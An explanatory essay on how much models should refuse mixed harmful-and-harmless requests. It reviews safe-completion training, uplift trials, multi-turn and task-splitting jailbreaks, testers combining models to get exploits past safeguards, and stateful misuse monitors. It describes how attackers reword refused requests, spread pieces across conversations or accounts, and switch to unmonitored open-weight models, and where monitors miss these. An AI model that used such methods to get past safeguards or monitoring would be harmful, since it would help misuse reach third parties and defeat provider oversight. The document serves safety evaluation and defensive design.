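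Refusing would have had no detectable effect on the main measure, which was completing the core sequence of tasks. But only 9 of the 153 participants finished, so the estimate is very imprecise. The data are compatible with language models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

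Language models seemed to help with some of the work. Among participants who had them, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of those who didn't, and the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants, but it was among those who attended nearly every session. Assembling DNA went less well, partly because the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and they would still have had YouTube if the models had refused to help.

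The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did not have to connect the separate tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, and the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial can't establish that today's models give novices little help, or that refusing a mixed request would stop a novice from getting help piece by piece.

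Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a much larger benefit on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Their novices spent up to 13 hours on a problem, and access to several language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Four of the benchmarks had expert scores, and on three of them the novices with language models outperformed experts who had the internet but no language models. Models may be better at supplying knowledge than at teaching someone to handle cells, which would explain the gap between the two studies. If so, a refusal would withhold more from a novice planning an experiment than from one carrying it out.

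Safeguards did not seem to hinder these participants. Of those with language models, 89.6% wrote nothing that the researchers took as a sign of difficulty with safeguards. This figure doesn't measure how often the models refused, since a participant could get around a refusal without mentioning it. Participants could also switch between models from different companies, so a refusal from one would have been only a small obstacle.

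### Where whole refusal could prevent harm

Refusing the whole request helps most clearly when the harmless part is the difficult part and the user is easily discouraged. A would-be fraudster who can write a convincing email but can't configure a mail server might give up after a full refusal, whereas partial compliance would have given them the server setup they lacked. Refusal could also stop someone acting on an impulse. In Anthropic's example of a man who wants a knife to kill his sister, where existing policy already calls for refusing, the delay could matter even though instructions for making a knife are easy to find.

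Refusing the whole request could also plausibly help against a novice who wants to make a pathogen. A partial reply that explains where the withheld step fits in could give the novice the outline of a plan, and a whole refusal without reasons would avoid this. A partial reply could also avoid it by answering the harmless question without saying how it connects to the rest. But when the whole subject is this dangerous, a developer may not want to rely on the model to judge what it can safely say.

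Whole refusal may also matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's help can consist of actions. Suppose an agent with access to the bank's systems exports the customer list, loads it into the mail tool and only then declines to write the email. The user then only has to write the message and send it. The user could not have gotten this help from a search engine, or from another model without the same access. An agent that considered the whole request before acting, and refused it, would leave the user with nothing prepared, although a user who asked only for the export, with an ordinary business reason, might still get it.

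## Are models trained to give partial answers easier to exploit?

If partial answers give attackers an opening, models trained to provide them should be easier to exploit than models trained only to refuse. OpenAI compared the two kinds of training when it adopted safe-completion for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its tests cover single replies in detail but not longer attacks, which matter more to this argument.

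### How safe-completion training works

Refusal training has its own weakness. When a model decides only whether to answer, an attacker can get a full answer by rewording the request. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with the question about setting off fireworks from a distance. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two versions of the question that asked for the same figures. o3 worked them out in full for the version that read like a technical exercise, and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

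Safe-completion bases the decision on the content of the reply rather than the user's apparent intent. In the first stage of training, every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written policy on which outputs are safe. The developers give a reasoning model the prompt and the policy, then collect its reasoning and answer. Another model filters out the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers when given only the prompt, so it has to apply the policy without having the text of it.

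These examples teach the model to choose between three kinds of reply:

- a direct answer, when the request is purely harmless
- a safe-completion, which gives high-level guidance without operational detail, when the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright
- a refusal with redirection, which gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives, when the model can't safely fulfill even part of the request

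A bare refusal is not among them.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and learns from the reward each one earns. Two grading models score every reply between 0 and 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 if the reply fully complies with the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and somewhere in between for borderline, minor violations. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the reply does what the user asked. It can also be high if the reply helps indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering relevant alternatives. The reward is

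$$r = h \times s$$

With invented scores, four replies to the same dangerous question might earn:

| Reply | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Partial answer that leaks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Because the two scores are multiplied, even a high helpfulness score cannot make up for a serious violation. If they were added instead, the full harmful answer would earn 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would favor refusal only slightly.

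However, the leaking answer in this example earns four times as much as the bare refusal, so a model that hadn't found the safe partial answer would learn to leak a little rather than refuse. A refusal with a good explanation and useful alternatives might score 0.5 for helpfulness, which would be enough to beat the leak. The result also depends on how strict the safety grader is. If it gave the leaking answer 0.8 for safety instead of 0.5, that answer would earn 0.64 and beat the safe one. The method needs a grader that reliably detects when a partial answer reveals too much.

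OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behavior. Under the old policy, a model refused if the prompt asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new test is whether the reply would make a harmful act meaningfully easier. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, but not targeted or step-by-step help.

A safe-completion gives less detail about what the user asked for, whereas a partial reply to the bank request would explain the mail tool in full and leave out the email. This reply would still earn a higher reward than refusing both parts, provided the safety grader didn't count the mail tool as help with the fraud. But the evidence about safe-completion applies only indirectly to requests like this one.

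### What OpenAI's tests found

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labeled each reply safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, using only what the user had written.

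The cleaner of the two comparisons used two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in whether they had refusal training or safe-completion training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. Those two also differ in architecture, training data and general capability, so GPT-5's results can't be attributed entirely to safe-completion training.

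| User's apparent intent | Safety in the controlled pair | Safety of GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Better |
| Dual-use | Better with safe-completion | 9 percentage points better |
| Malicious | Similar overall, slightly worse on illicit topics | 10 percentage points better |

The slight decline on malicious prompts about illicit topics is the result most favorable to the foothold argument, which is about malicious users. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. We might expect minor failures from a reward that can rank a small leak above a bare refusal, but they did not test this explanation.

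Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point in the controlled pair. On the four-point scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a reply that only offers safety education scores 2, and a partial answer or a concrete alternative scores 3. A model could therefore gain a point just by explaining why something is dangerous, which wouldn't help an attacker. The averages don't show how much of the gain came from such explanations and how much from partial help, so we can't tell whether malicious users got anything they could use.

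A separate grader, which did not see OpenAI's policy, rated how much harm each reply could do. Unsafe replies from the safe-completion models tended to be less severe. The difference was large on a set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful (11.0% moderate, 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe replies, so the proportional drop in moderately or highly harmful replies was larger across all replies than among unsafe ones. In the controlled pair, the models were about equally safe on the biology prompts, and the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher on helpfulness.

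The automated safety grades apply the same policies that the training rewarded, so a model could score well by learning the grader's criteria. Yuan and colleagues therefore also showed replies to 2,000 prompts on illicit topics to human reviewers, who used their own judgment instead of the company's policy. Three to five people judged each pair of replies without knowing which model wrote which.

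In the controlled pair, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. They rated 90% of GPT-5's replies as safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5's reply more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32% of the time. Replies that reviewers considered clearly unsafe were a third less common from the safe-completion model than from the refusal-trained model, and half as common from GPT-5 as from o3.

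The reviewers judged safety only by the risk of enabling harm, and they rated the model that gave more help slightly safer. If partial answers were generally dangerous by themselves, the reviewers should have noticed. This is good evidence against refusing whole requests to prevent harm from a single reply. The foothold argument, however, is about what the attacker does with that reply afterwards.

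### Safe replies that add up

Safe-completion training scores one reply at a time. Suppose an attacker obtains two partial answers, each with a helpfulness score of 0.6 and a safety score of 1. Each earns a reward of 0.6, so the training would encourage both, even if together they amount to the full harmful answer. A grader that scored the two together would then give them a safety score of 0, and the reward would be 0.

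When both answers come from the same conversation, the formula would allow a grader to take the earlier one into account, because the grader's prompt could include the previous exchanges. Whether a model learns to watch for such combinations would depend on how many appear in its training, and Yuan and colleagues describe none. If the attacker asks for the pieces in separate conversations, no score for a single conversation can reflect the combination.

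Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a test in which an attacker responds to what the model has said. The automated graders could handle multi-turn conversations, but they are instructed to score only the final reply for helpfulness and severity. If a model gave away half of a plan in an early reply and the other half in its final one, the first half would therefore not count toward the score.

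The prompts also came from ordinary ChatGPT use, and each model received the same set, with none adapted to a model that offers partial answers and alternatives. An attacker who knows that a model will usually offer something might phrase requests to get as much as possible from it. Refusal-trained models had already faced years of attempts to get around them, including the sort of disguised request that o3 answered in full. Tests on fixed prompts could therefore make a new method look more robust than it will be once attackers have studied it.

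### Harmful content in the alternatives

Safe-completion also rewards a model for suggesting alternatives when it declines, and these suggestions can contain harmful content. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (Wang, Sycara and Xie, 2026) obtained harmful content from the "safe alternatives" that GPT-5-thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered in place of a direct answer. However, its attacks succeeded less often overall on these two models than on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

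They attribute this to safe-completion, but they did not attack a refusal-trained model that was otherwise the same as GPT-5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ from GPT-5 in too many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't represent pure refusal training either. Yuan and colleagues point out that Anthropic reported training an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to prefer replies that are both within policy and more helpful.

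Wang and colleagues' method of classifying successful attacks also makes harmful alternatives look like a special problem of well-defended models. They attribute a success to the alternatives only if the model never gave a harmful direct answer. A model that readily answers directly will therefore have few successes attributed to its alternatives, however harmful those are. When developers train it to stop answering directly, the share attributed to alternatives will rise even if the alternatives get no worse. Attackers care about total successes, which were lower on the models with stronger safeguards.

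The finding still matters for how developers design partial replies. A safety grader has to check the suggestions as carefully as the answer, and it may pass them too easily because they come with a refusal. *ALTSTEER* proposes keeping the refusal and adding explanations and constructive alternatives, instead of replacing it with safe content on the topic. This would satisfy someone who wants models to keep refusing, but the suggestions could still reveal too much.

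Anthropic found something similar without any attack. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Without those safeguards or any instructions from Anthropic's chat app, the model answered 94.67% of harmful requests without facilitating the harm, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case, it declined to give the dose for an injection but described specific ways to make injecting safer.

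Whether that reply was a failure is debatable. Public health services give similar advice to people who inject drugs, to prevent infections and overdoses. Anthropic also says it grades this test conservatively to catch more kinds of possible failure, and many of the replies it marked down discouraged drug use. Still, the reply is a clear example of a model refusing one part of a request and revealing more than its developer wanted when answering the rest.

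When Anthropic's model was given the chat app's instructions, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful reply fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while refusals of benign requests on sensitive subjects rose from 0% to 0.34%. These figures cover all kinds of failure, and the benign requests contained no harmful part, so they don't show how the instructions affected requests that mix harmful and harmless parts. But they suggest that a developer can make a model's replies safer without making it refuse many more harmless requests.

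### Longer conversations with current models

System cards, companies' reports on a new model's abilities and safety, now often include tests of longer conversations. For Anthropic's multi-turn tests, policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor Mythos 5 overall, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The chat app's instructions improved its results here too.

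The model did much worse in conversations than on single requests. On child safety, without the app's instructions, it gave harmless replies to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations, with a margin of error of six points. This gap is too large to be explained only by a conversation giving the model more chances to fail. With a 99.9% chance of passing each of ten replies, it would pass about 99% of such conversations. For it to pass only 84%, its chance of passing each reply would have to be about 98.3%.

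Earlier helpful answers could partly explain the gap between single requests and conversations, but so could the simulated users, who gradually steered the conversation towards harm and sometimes claimed to be researchers or people protecting children. The two tests also used different grading criteria. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much partial answers help an attacker.

Anthropic's reviewers described two recurring weaknesses in the conversations. The model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The second weakness is close to what you'd expect if the foothold argument is right, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the model relaxed its limits more often after helping with part of the request than after refusing all of it.

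In other conversations, the model kept to a partial answer. During tests on influence operations, it helped with legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but would not write the coordinated posting schedule or create the account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people. The reviewers cited this as an example of the model still refusing the most harmful steps even when it had engaged further than they wanted.

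Whether such a conversation counts as a failure depends on the company's scoring rule. In its new tests on influence operations, which cover 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, Anthropic counts partial assistance towards a harmful outcome as harmful even if the model doesn't complete the request. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI checks whether the model produced output that OpenAI's policy disallows, so a partial reply that contains nothing disallowed would pass even if it helped the user towards a harmful aim.

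OpenAI also made its test difficult on purpose, choosing conversations that resemble hard cases from real use and that existing models did not yet handle well. The company warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. They help track progress between models, but they don't show how often an attacker would succeed or whether a partial answer was the reason.

How much a model helps and how early it raises concerns can change separately, as some of Anthropic's other recent models show. According to Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the model behaved about as well over several messages as Opus 4.8, but when it was trying to reduce harm, its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than the company wanted. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation than previous models had. Such a model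 could help with an innocent first step and still object before the harmful one.

The Fable 5.1 card also reports ten sessions in which outside testers tried to get working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) from the version with full safeguards. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal, so the testers asked only for general explanations and small, self-contained tools. Six sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers succeeded only by having a less capable model supply the critical steps that turned the material into an attack. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved comparable results on their own.

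As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, refusing the whole task did not stop testers who combined two models, although needing a second model and a lot of manual work limited what they got.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had an automated attacker question Fable 5.1 about 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics. The attacker got useful information on only two topics, both dual-use, which is fewer than most published attacks on older models would lead us to expect. However, Fable 5.1 also has separate classifiers that block risky exchanges, so the result doesn't show how well the model's training in what to answer would have worked alone.

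Most of the results in these cards are comparisons between successive models. They can't isolate the effect of partial answers, because each new model differs from the last in many other ways. OpenAI's controlled pair would allow a much better test. Researchers could run the same adaptive attackers against both versions, with the same number of attempts, and have judges assess everything the attacker collected, including any alternatives the model suggested.

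Either version could be easier to exploit. The refusal-trained model might do worse because a well-disguised request gets a complete answer, as it did with o3, while the safe-completion model might do worse because its partial answers and suggestions accumulate. The researchers could then repeat the attacks, sending each message in a new conversation. If the safe-completion model's disadvantage disappeared, its earlier answers must have been influencing its later ones. If the disadvantage remained, the attackers were benefiting from the content of the partial answers, which they could carry from one conversation to the next.

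## Can monitoring whole conversations and accounts replace refusal?

Even if partial answers do accumulate, developers can still allow them. The main alternative to whole refusal is to help with each harmless part and intervene when the sequence of requests shows a harmful aim. A stateful monitor, which evaluates requests together instead of one at a time, can intervene from outside the model. Developers can also train the model to stop partway through a conversation.

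With the bank request, the model would set up the mail tool but decline to write the fraudulent email, and the monitor would record both. If the same user later asked for a copy of the bank's login page, the monitor could connect that to the earlier request. This is easier when the first request is mixed, because it contains both parts of the plan, while a user who splits the task from the start reveals much less.

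### What a monitor reads and when it acts

The simplest monitor reads only the latest message. A stateful monitor rereads the conversation so far, or just its most suspicious passages, and some stateful monitors also read the user's earlier conversations. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, most of the monitors are language models that rate suspicion from 1 to 10, either after every message or only after the agent's messages. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold that the provider sets. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but flags more honest users.

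Repeated attempts can reveal as much as the requests themselves. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-copies of requests the model has already refused and for sudden shifts in what the user wants.

The timing of an alarm matters because nobody can recall stolen data or a sent email. In one 72-message example from the benchmark, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it emails the stolen data to the attacker. At message 1 there would have been no harmful action to flag, and an alarm at message 71 would have come too late. The benchmark defines the harm window as the period from the first harmful commitment to the completion of the goal.

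After an alarm, the provider can block the reply or action, warn the user, restrict what the account can do, or send the case to a human reviewer. The best choice depends on how often the alarms are right. An honest user loses little if the provider blocks one reply by mistake, but a lot if it closes the account.

### Detecting a split task within one conversation

Chen and colleagues (2025) built the DecomposedHarm dataset to test lightweight sequential monitors, which reread all requests so far each time a new one arrives. The dataset's agent portion has 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones, each split into a series of requests. The harmful tasks have between three and thirteen requests, typically seven, and a label marks the request at which the harm becomes achievable.

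Chen and colleagues counted any alarm at or before the labeled request as a success. This rewards early detection, but it also gives a monitor full credit for an alarm on the first request, even if nothing in that request was suspicious.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* turned these tasks into full conversations. An open-weight model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its actions. The researchers then measured how many harmful conversations each monitor could flag while raising alarms on no more than 10% of the harmless ones. These are the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

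| What the monitor judges | Flagged at any point | Flagged within the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The tasks so far, taken together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious quotes from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| The user's requests and tool results (Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt) | 94.4% | 13.6% |

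Reading the whole conversation raised detection from 78.4% to about 95%. The monitor did surprisingly well even without any history, which suggests that most of these conversations contained at least one action that looked suspicious by itself. But in DecompBench, guard models classified about 97% of the subtasks as harmless. Such well-disguised attacks would probably be harder to detect, so the detection rate of about 95% may not apply to them.

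Some sequential monitors do far worse. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes one that caught only 12.1% of successful jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 15.1% of the other conversations. A monitor that only adds up per-message scores will miss an attack in which every message scores low.

The benchmark's researchers also ran all nine prompts that Chen and colleagues wrote for their monitors. With four of the prompts, Gemma 4 gave its highest score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations, so no threshold could meet the 10% limit. With the other five, it detected 92.7% to 94.9% of the harmful conversations, but its first alarm fell within the harm window in only 6.4% to 26.1% of them.

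Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm still stops an attacker, and the 10% limit already accounts for honest users, so poor timing is less of a failure than the table suggests. But an early alarm would leave the provider with little evidence to justify a serious penalty. A monitor that intervenes during preparation also comes close to refusing the whole task, when monitoring was supposed to make refusal unnecessary.

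Monitors also flagged harmful requests that the agent had refused. The researchers copied the harmful conversations but changed them so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies on most of the models tested. After a partial reply to the bank request, a similar alarm could interrupt a user even though the model had already declined to write the email. But the attempt is still evidence about the user, so a provider might reasonably want to record it without blocking anything.

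A 10% false-alarm rate would be unworkable for a service with millions of users. With Gemma 4, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type could not meet a 2% limit, because even the highest threshold flagged too many harmless conversations.

Rereading a conversation also takes more compute as the conversation grows. If a conversation has $N$ messages of equal length, a monitor that reads each message once processes $N$ messages, while one that rereads the whole conversation after each new message processes $N(N+1)/2$. For the 72-message example, that is 2,628 messages, about 37 times as many. Providers can reduce the compute by scoring only the agent's messages or by using a smaller model.

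Smaller models seem to do this task well. The benchmark measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful conversation as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Monitors that reread the conversation scored at least 0.90 even when they ran on a model with 2 billion parameters, which supports Chen and colleagues' claim that cheap models can do this work.

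### Following users across conversations

Monitoring each conversation separately can't catch someone who sends each piece of a harmful task in a new conversation. In their 2025 work on covert misuse, Brown and colleagues tested monitors that track a user across conversations. A simple version keeps only the user's most recent queries, so it can miss harmful ones from earlier in a long history. A better version keeps the 30 most suspicious queries, however old they are, and has a language model evaluate them together. If the model classifies the user as harmful, the provider denies all further requests from that user.

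The researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier queries. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, keeping the most suspicious queries raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller safety classifier they had trained on examples of the same attack, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The method adds fairly little overhead because it stores few queries and makes one extra model call.

However, with the threshold set to catch 90% of attackers, only 13.0% to 18.7% of alarms were correct. A monitor that judged queries one at a time did almost as well when 1 query in 10 was harmful, with 15.6% of its alarms correct, but fewer than 0.1% were correct when 1 query in 4,000 was harmful. Remembering the most suspicious queries therefore helps most when an attacker's harmful queries are rare.

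The test was harder than ordinary monitoring in one respect, because its harmless queries were pieces of WMDP questions, which cover hazardous subjects. The monitor had to distinguish attackers from people asking about the same fields. Customers asking for recipes or spreadsheet help should set off fewer false alarms.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes recording what a user has obtained instead of what the user seems to want. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack, such as a form that captures passwords or a phishing email. A language model then reads the assistant's output from each conversation and marks which components it contains. The monitor combines these marks for each account and raises an alarm once the user has collected enough components of any one attack.

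Monitoring whole accounts suits partial compliance well. After a partial reply to the bank request, the record would show a mail tool but no fraudulent email, so the tool alone would not make the user look like a fraudster. If a later conversation produced the email, the monitor would have both the tool and the email on record.

Isak and Dressman compared three monitors on 336 scenarios. One that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6% of attacks, one that kept the most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, and one that recorded components caught 75.0%. About 95% of each monitor's alarms were correct. The second and third monitors caught many more attacks than the first, but the difference between those two is about five attacks if half of the scenarios were attacks, so it could be due to chance.

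Magnet relies on a list of attack components, so it can miss an attack whose components aren't on the list. Its tests covered only phishing and a homemade incendiary device, and each user in them had only one account.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last problem by linking similar activity from different accounts. The monitor gives every request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. A language model examines a group only if enough suspicious activity builds up in it, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

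The test hid attacks on computer systems among harmless conversations, and an attack counted as detected if the monitor blocked any part of it. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor detected 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor detected 75.0% of attacks, with false alarms on 2.72%. At a hundred to one, with false alarms on 1.47% of harmless conversations, the monitor detected 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary monitor detected 55%.

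Linking accounts helped, but less than one might expect, partly because an ordinary monitor has many chances to detect at least one piece of an attack. Detection also fell as harmless traffic grew, and a real service has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.

Six testers who could see how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it. The monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse versions of the same attack across accounts. If a user rewords a refused request in a new conversation, the earlier refusal is no longer in the model's context, but the provider can still have a record of it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say their method does not solve the problem, because a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

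### Training a model to stop partway

A model can also watch the conversation itself. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models could usually recognize a harmful request but often helped anyway. The researchers attribute this to training on mathematics and programming, which teaches a model to go straight from understanding a problem to solving it.

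Their remedy adds a step between restating the problem and solving it, where the model judges whether the request is harmful and refuses if it is. They taught this pattern with 1,000 examples, about 900 of them harmful, and tested the models with an automated version of Crescendo that could send up to eight messages.

Across ten tasks and four model sizes, harmful replies fell from 21 of 40 attacks (52.5%) before the training to 6 (15%) after it. The drop is too large to attribute easily to chance, but the evidence that this method beats other safety training is weaker, because models trained with a rival method, STAR-1, produced harmful replies in 9 of the 40 attacks. Some of the tasks were also mild, such as a profane rant about inflation, and refusing those prevents little harm.

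In the one conversation the paper describes, about self-harm, the trained model refused when the questions moved from explaining self-harm toward justifying it, and it kept refusing as the attacker persisted. If models generally behave this way, a model that helps early in a conversation can still refuse later. For example, a model that had set up the mail tool could still refuse to write the email, however the user asked for it.

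One conversation can't show how common this is, and In and colleagues did not measure when in each conversation the model refused. In other conversations it may have refused from the beginning, which would be closer to whole refusal. The training did make the models more likely to refuse in general. On harmless requests chosen because they might sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from under 1% to between 11.2% and 31.6%, depending on model size.

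More training data seems to reduce refusals of harmless requests, which fell to 2.4% on both models tested when the researchers used 3,000 examples. But the result against gradual escalation comes from models trained on 1,000 examples, and the paper doesn't report whether the less cautious models trained on 3,000 would resist it as well.

Stopping partway also leaves the user with everything the model has already said, which may be all that a decomposition attacker needs.

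### Activity that a provider can't or shouldn't watch

A monitor can only connect activity that its provider can attribute to the same person or group. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker needs time and money to open extra accounts, especially if the provider verifies payment details or identities as a bank would. Such checks might deter a casual fraudster more than a state-backed group. When an attacker uses several companies' models, no single company has the whole sequence of requests unless the companies share information.

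An attacker can also avoid monitoring by using an open-weight model, but how much this matters depends on what help they still need from a monitored one. On 50 difficult biology questions in a 2025 study by Brown and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% correctly alone and 78% with help from GPT-5. Qwen3-235B, a newer open-weight model, answered 73% correctly with or without that help. The researchers had used Qwen3 to help select the questions, which may have raised its score, but in its case neither monitoring GPT-5 nor a refusal from GPT-5 would have prevented anything.

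Monitoring also reduces honest users' privacy, which refusal does not. The provider has to keep records for several months to recognize a pattern that spans them. A store of each person's most suspicious queries could contain questions about drugs, illness or crime, which are likely among the most sensitive things they typed. Magnet's list of components would reveal less if it leaked, though a model still has to read every conversation to compile it. Linking accounts reduces privacy further, because it compares the activity of people who have no connection to each other.

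Human review adds to this intrusion, since a stranger may read a conversation that turns out to be innocent. A provider could limit long-term monitoring to a few severe harms, such as biological weapons, and delete other records quickly. It would then miss more fraud, including slow versions of the bank scheme.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare enough. Let $p$ be the share of sequences that are harmful, $d$ the share of those that the monitor detects, and $f$ the share of harmless sequences that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is

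$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose 1 sequence in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful sequences and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million sequences, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or about 1 in 112, would be correct.

With Gemma 4's best detection rate in the benchmark, 95.6%, and the 10% limit on false alarms, about 1 alarm in 1,050 would be correct. In the first example, half the alarms would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000 harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 may come close to this. It caught 54.9% of the benchmark's harmful conversations with no false alarms, but its test included only about 130 harmless ones, too few to show a rate that low. About 95% of Magnet's alarms were correct, but only because attacks were common in its test.

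Checking every alarm with a second monitor would help. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 81 attackers and about 100 honest users would still be flagged, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the two monitors would probably make some of the same mistakes, because both could flag a security researcher's questions.

Checking all 10,089 alarms by hand would take about 840 hours at five minutes each. If the provider instead closed accounts automatically, it would shut out 111 honest users for every attacker. Asking the model to be more careful with its next few replies would inconvenience those users much less, and the provider could reserve human review for the most dangerous subjects.

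The rarity of attacks is less of a problem for a model that declines only the harmful part of a request. It can refuse to write the bank email without working out whether the user is a criminal, and the honest majority still get their mail tool. A monitor can therefore reduce the need to refuse the harmless part, but it is a poor substitute for refusing the harmful part.

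## What does whole refusal cost, and how do developers set the line?

If a model refuses the whole bank request, every honest sender loses the mail tool. Whether the refusal is worth it depends on how much those people lose and how much fraud it prevents. There is better evidence about the loss than about the fraud prevented, although most of it comes from users' ratings and companies' own tests.

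### How people rate a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States each rate a chatbot's replies to eight questions. The researchers supplied a motive for each question. For a question about how to check someone's academic achievements, the motive might be to verify a job candidate's education or to break into a university's database. Half of each person's motives were harmless and half were malicious. For some participants, the chatbot fully answered the questions with harmless motives and refused the others, and for the rest it did the reverse.

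The refusals took four forms: direct refusal without a reason, refusal with a reason, redirection that declined but offered related information, and partial compliance. The paper uses "partial compliance" to mean a deliberately vague answer that never mentions withholding anything.

The participants with harmless motives stand in for honest users. Their average ratings, calculated here from the paper's regression results, were as follows on scales from 1 to 7:

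| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Would use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Vague answer | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Redirection | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Direct refusal | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 5.4 |

A direct refusal scored about four points lower on helpfulness than a full answer, while a vague answer scored about one and a half points lower. Giving a reason for the refusal helped only a little.

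These figures don't measure how people would rate a partial reply to the bank request. Like a redirection, that reply would openly decline part of the request, the email, but it would also fully answer the other half by explaining the mail tool. The vague answers did no part of the job properly and hid the gap. Ratings of a partial reply might depend on what the person mainly wanted, ranging from close to a full answer for the tool to close to a refusal for the email.

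The vague answers were designed to hide what they left out, which may also explain part of their appeal, yet participants rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. A developer that requires its models to admit when they are declining can't use this concealment to make refusals more appealing.

Participants with malicious motives also liked full answers best, so the ratings measure what people want rather than what is safe to give them. All the participants were playing a role, with no real task or deadline, so real users might be more annoyed by a refusal, or might just reword the question.

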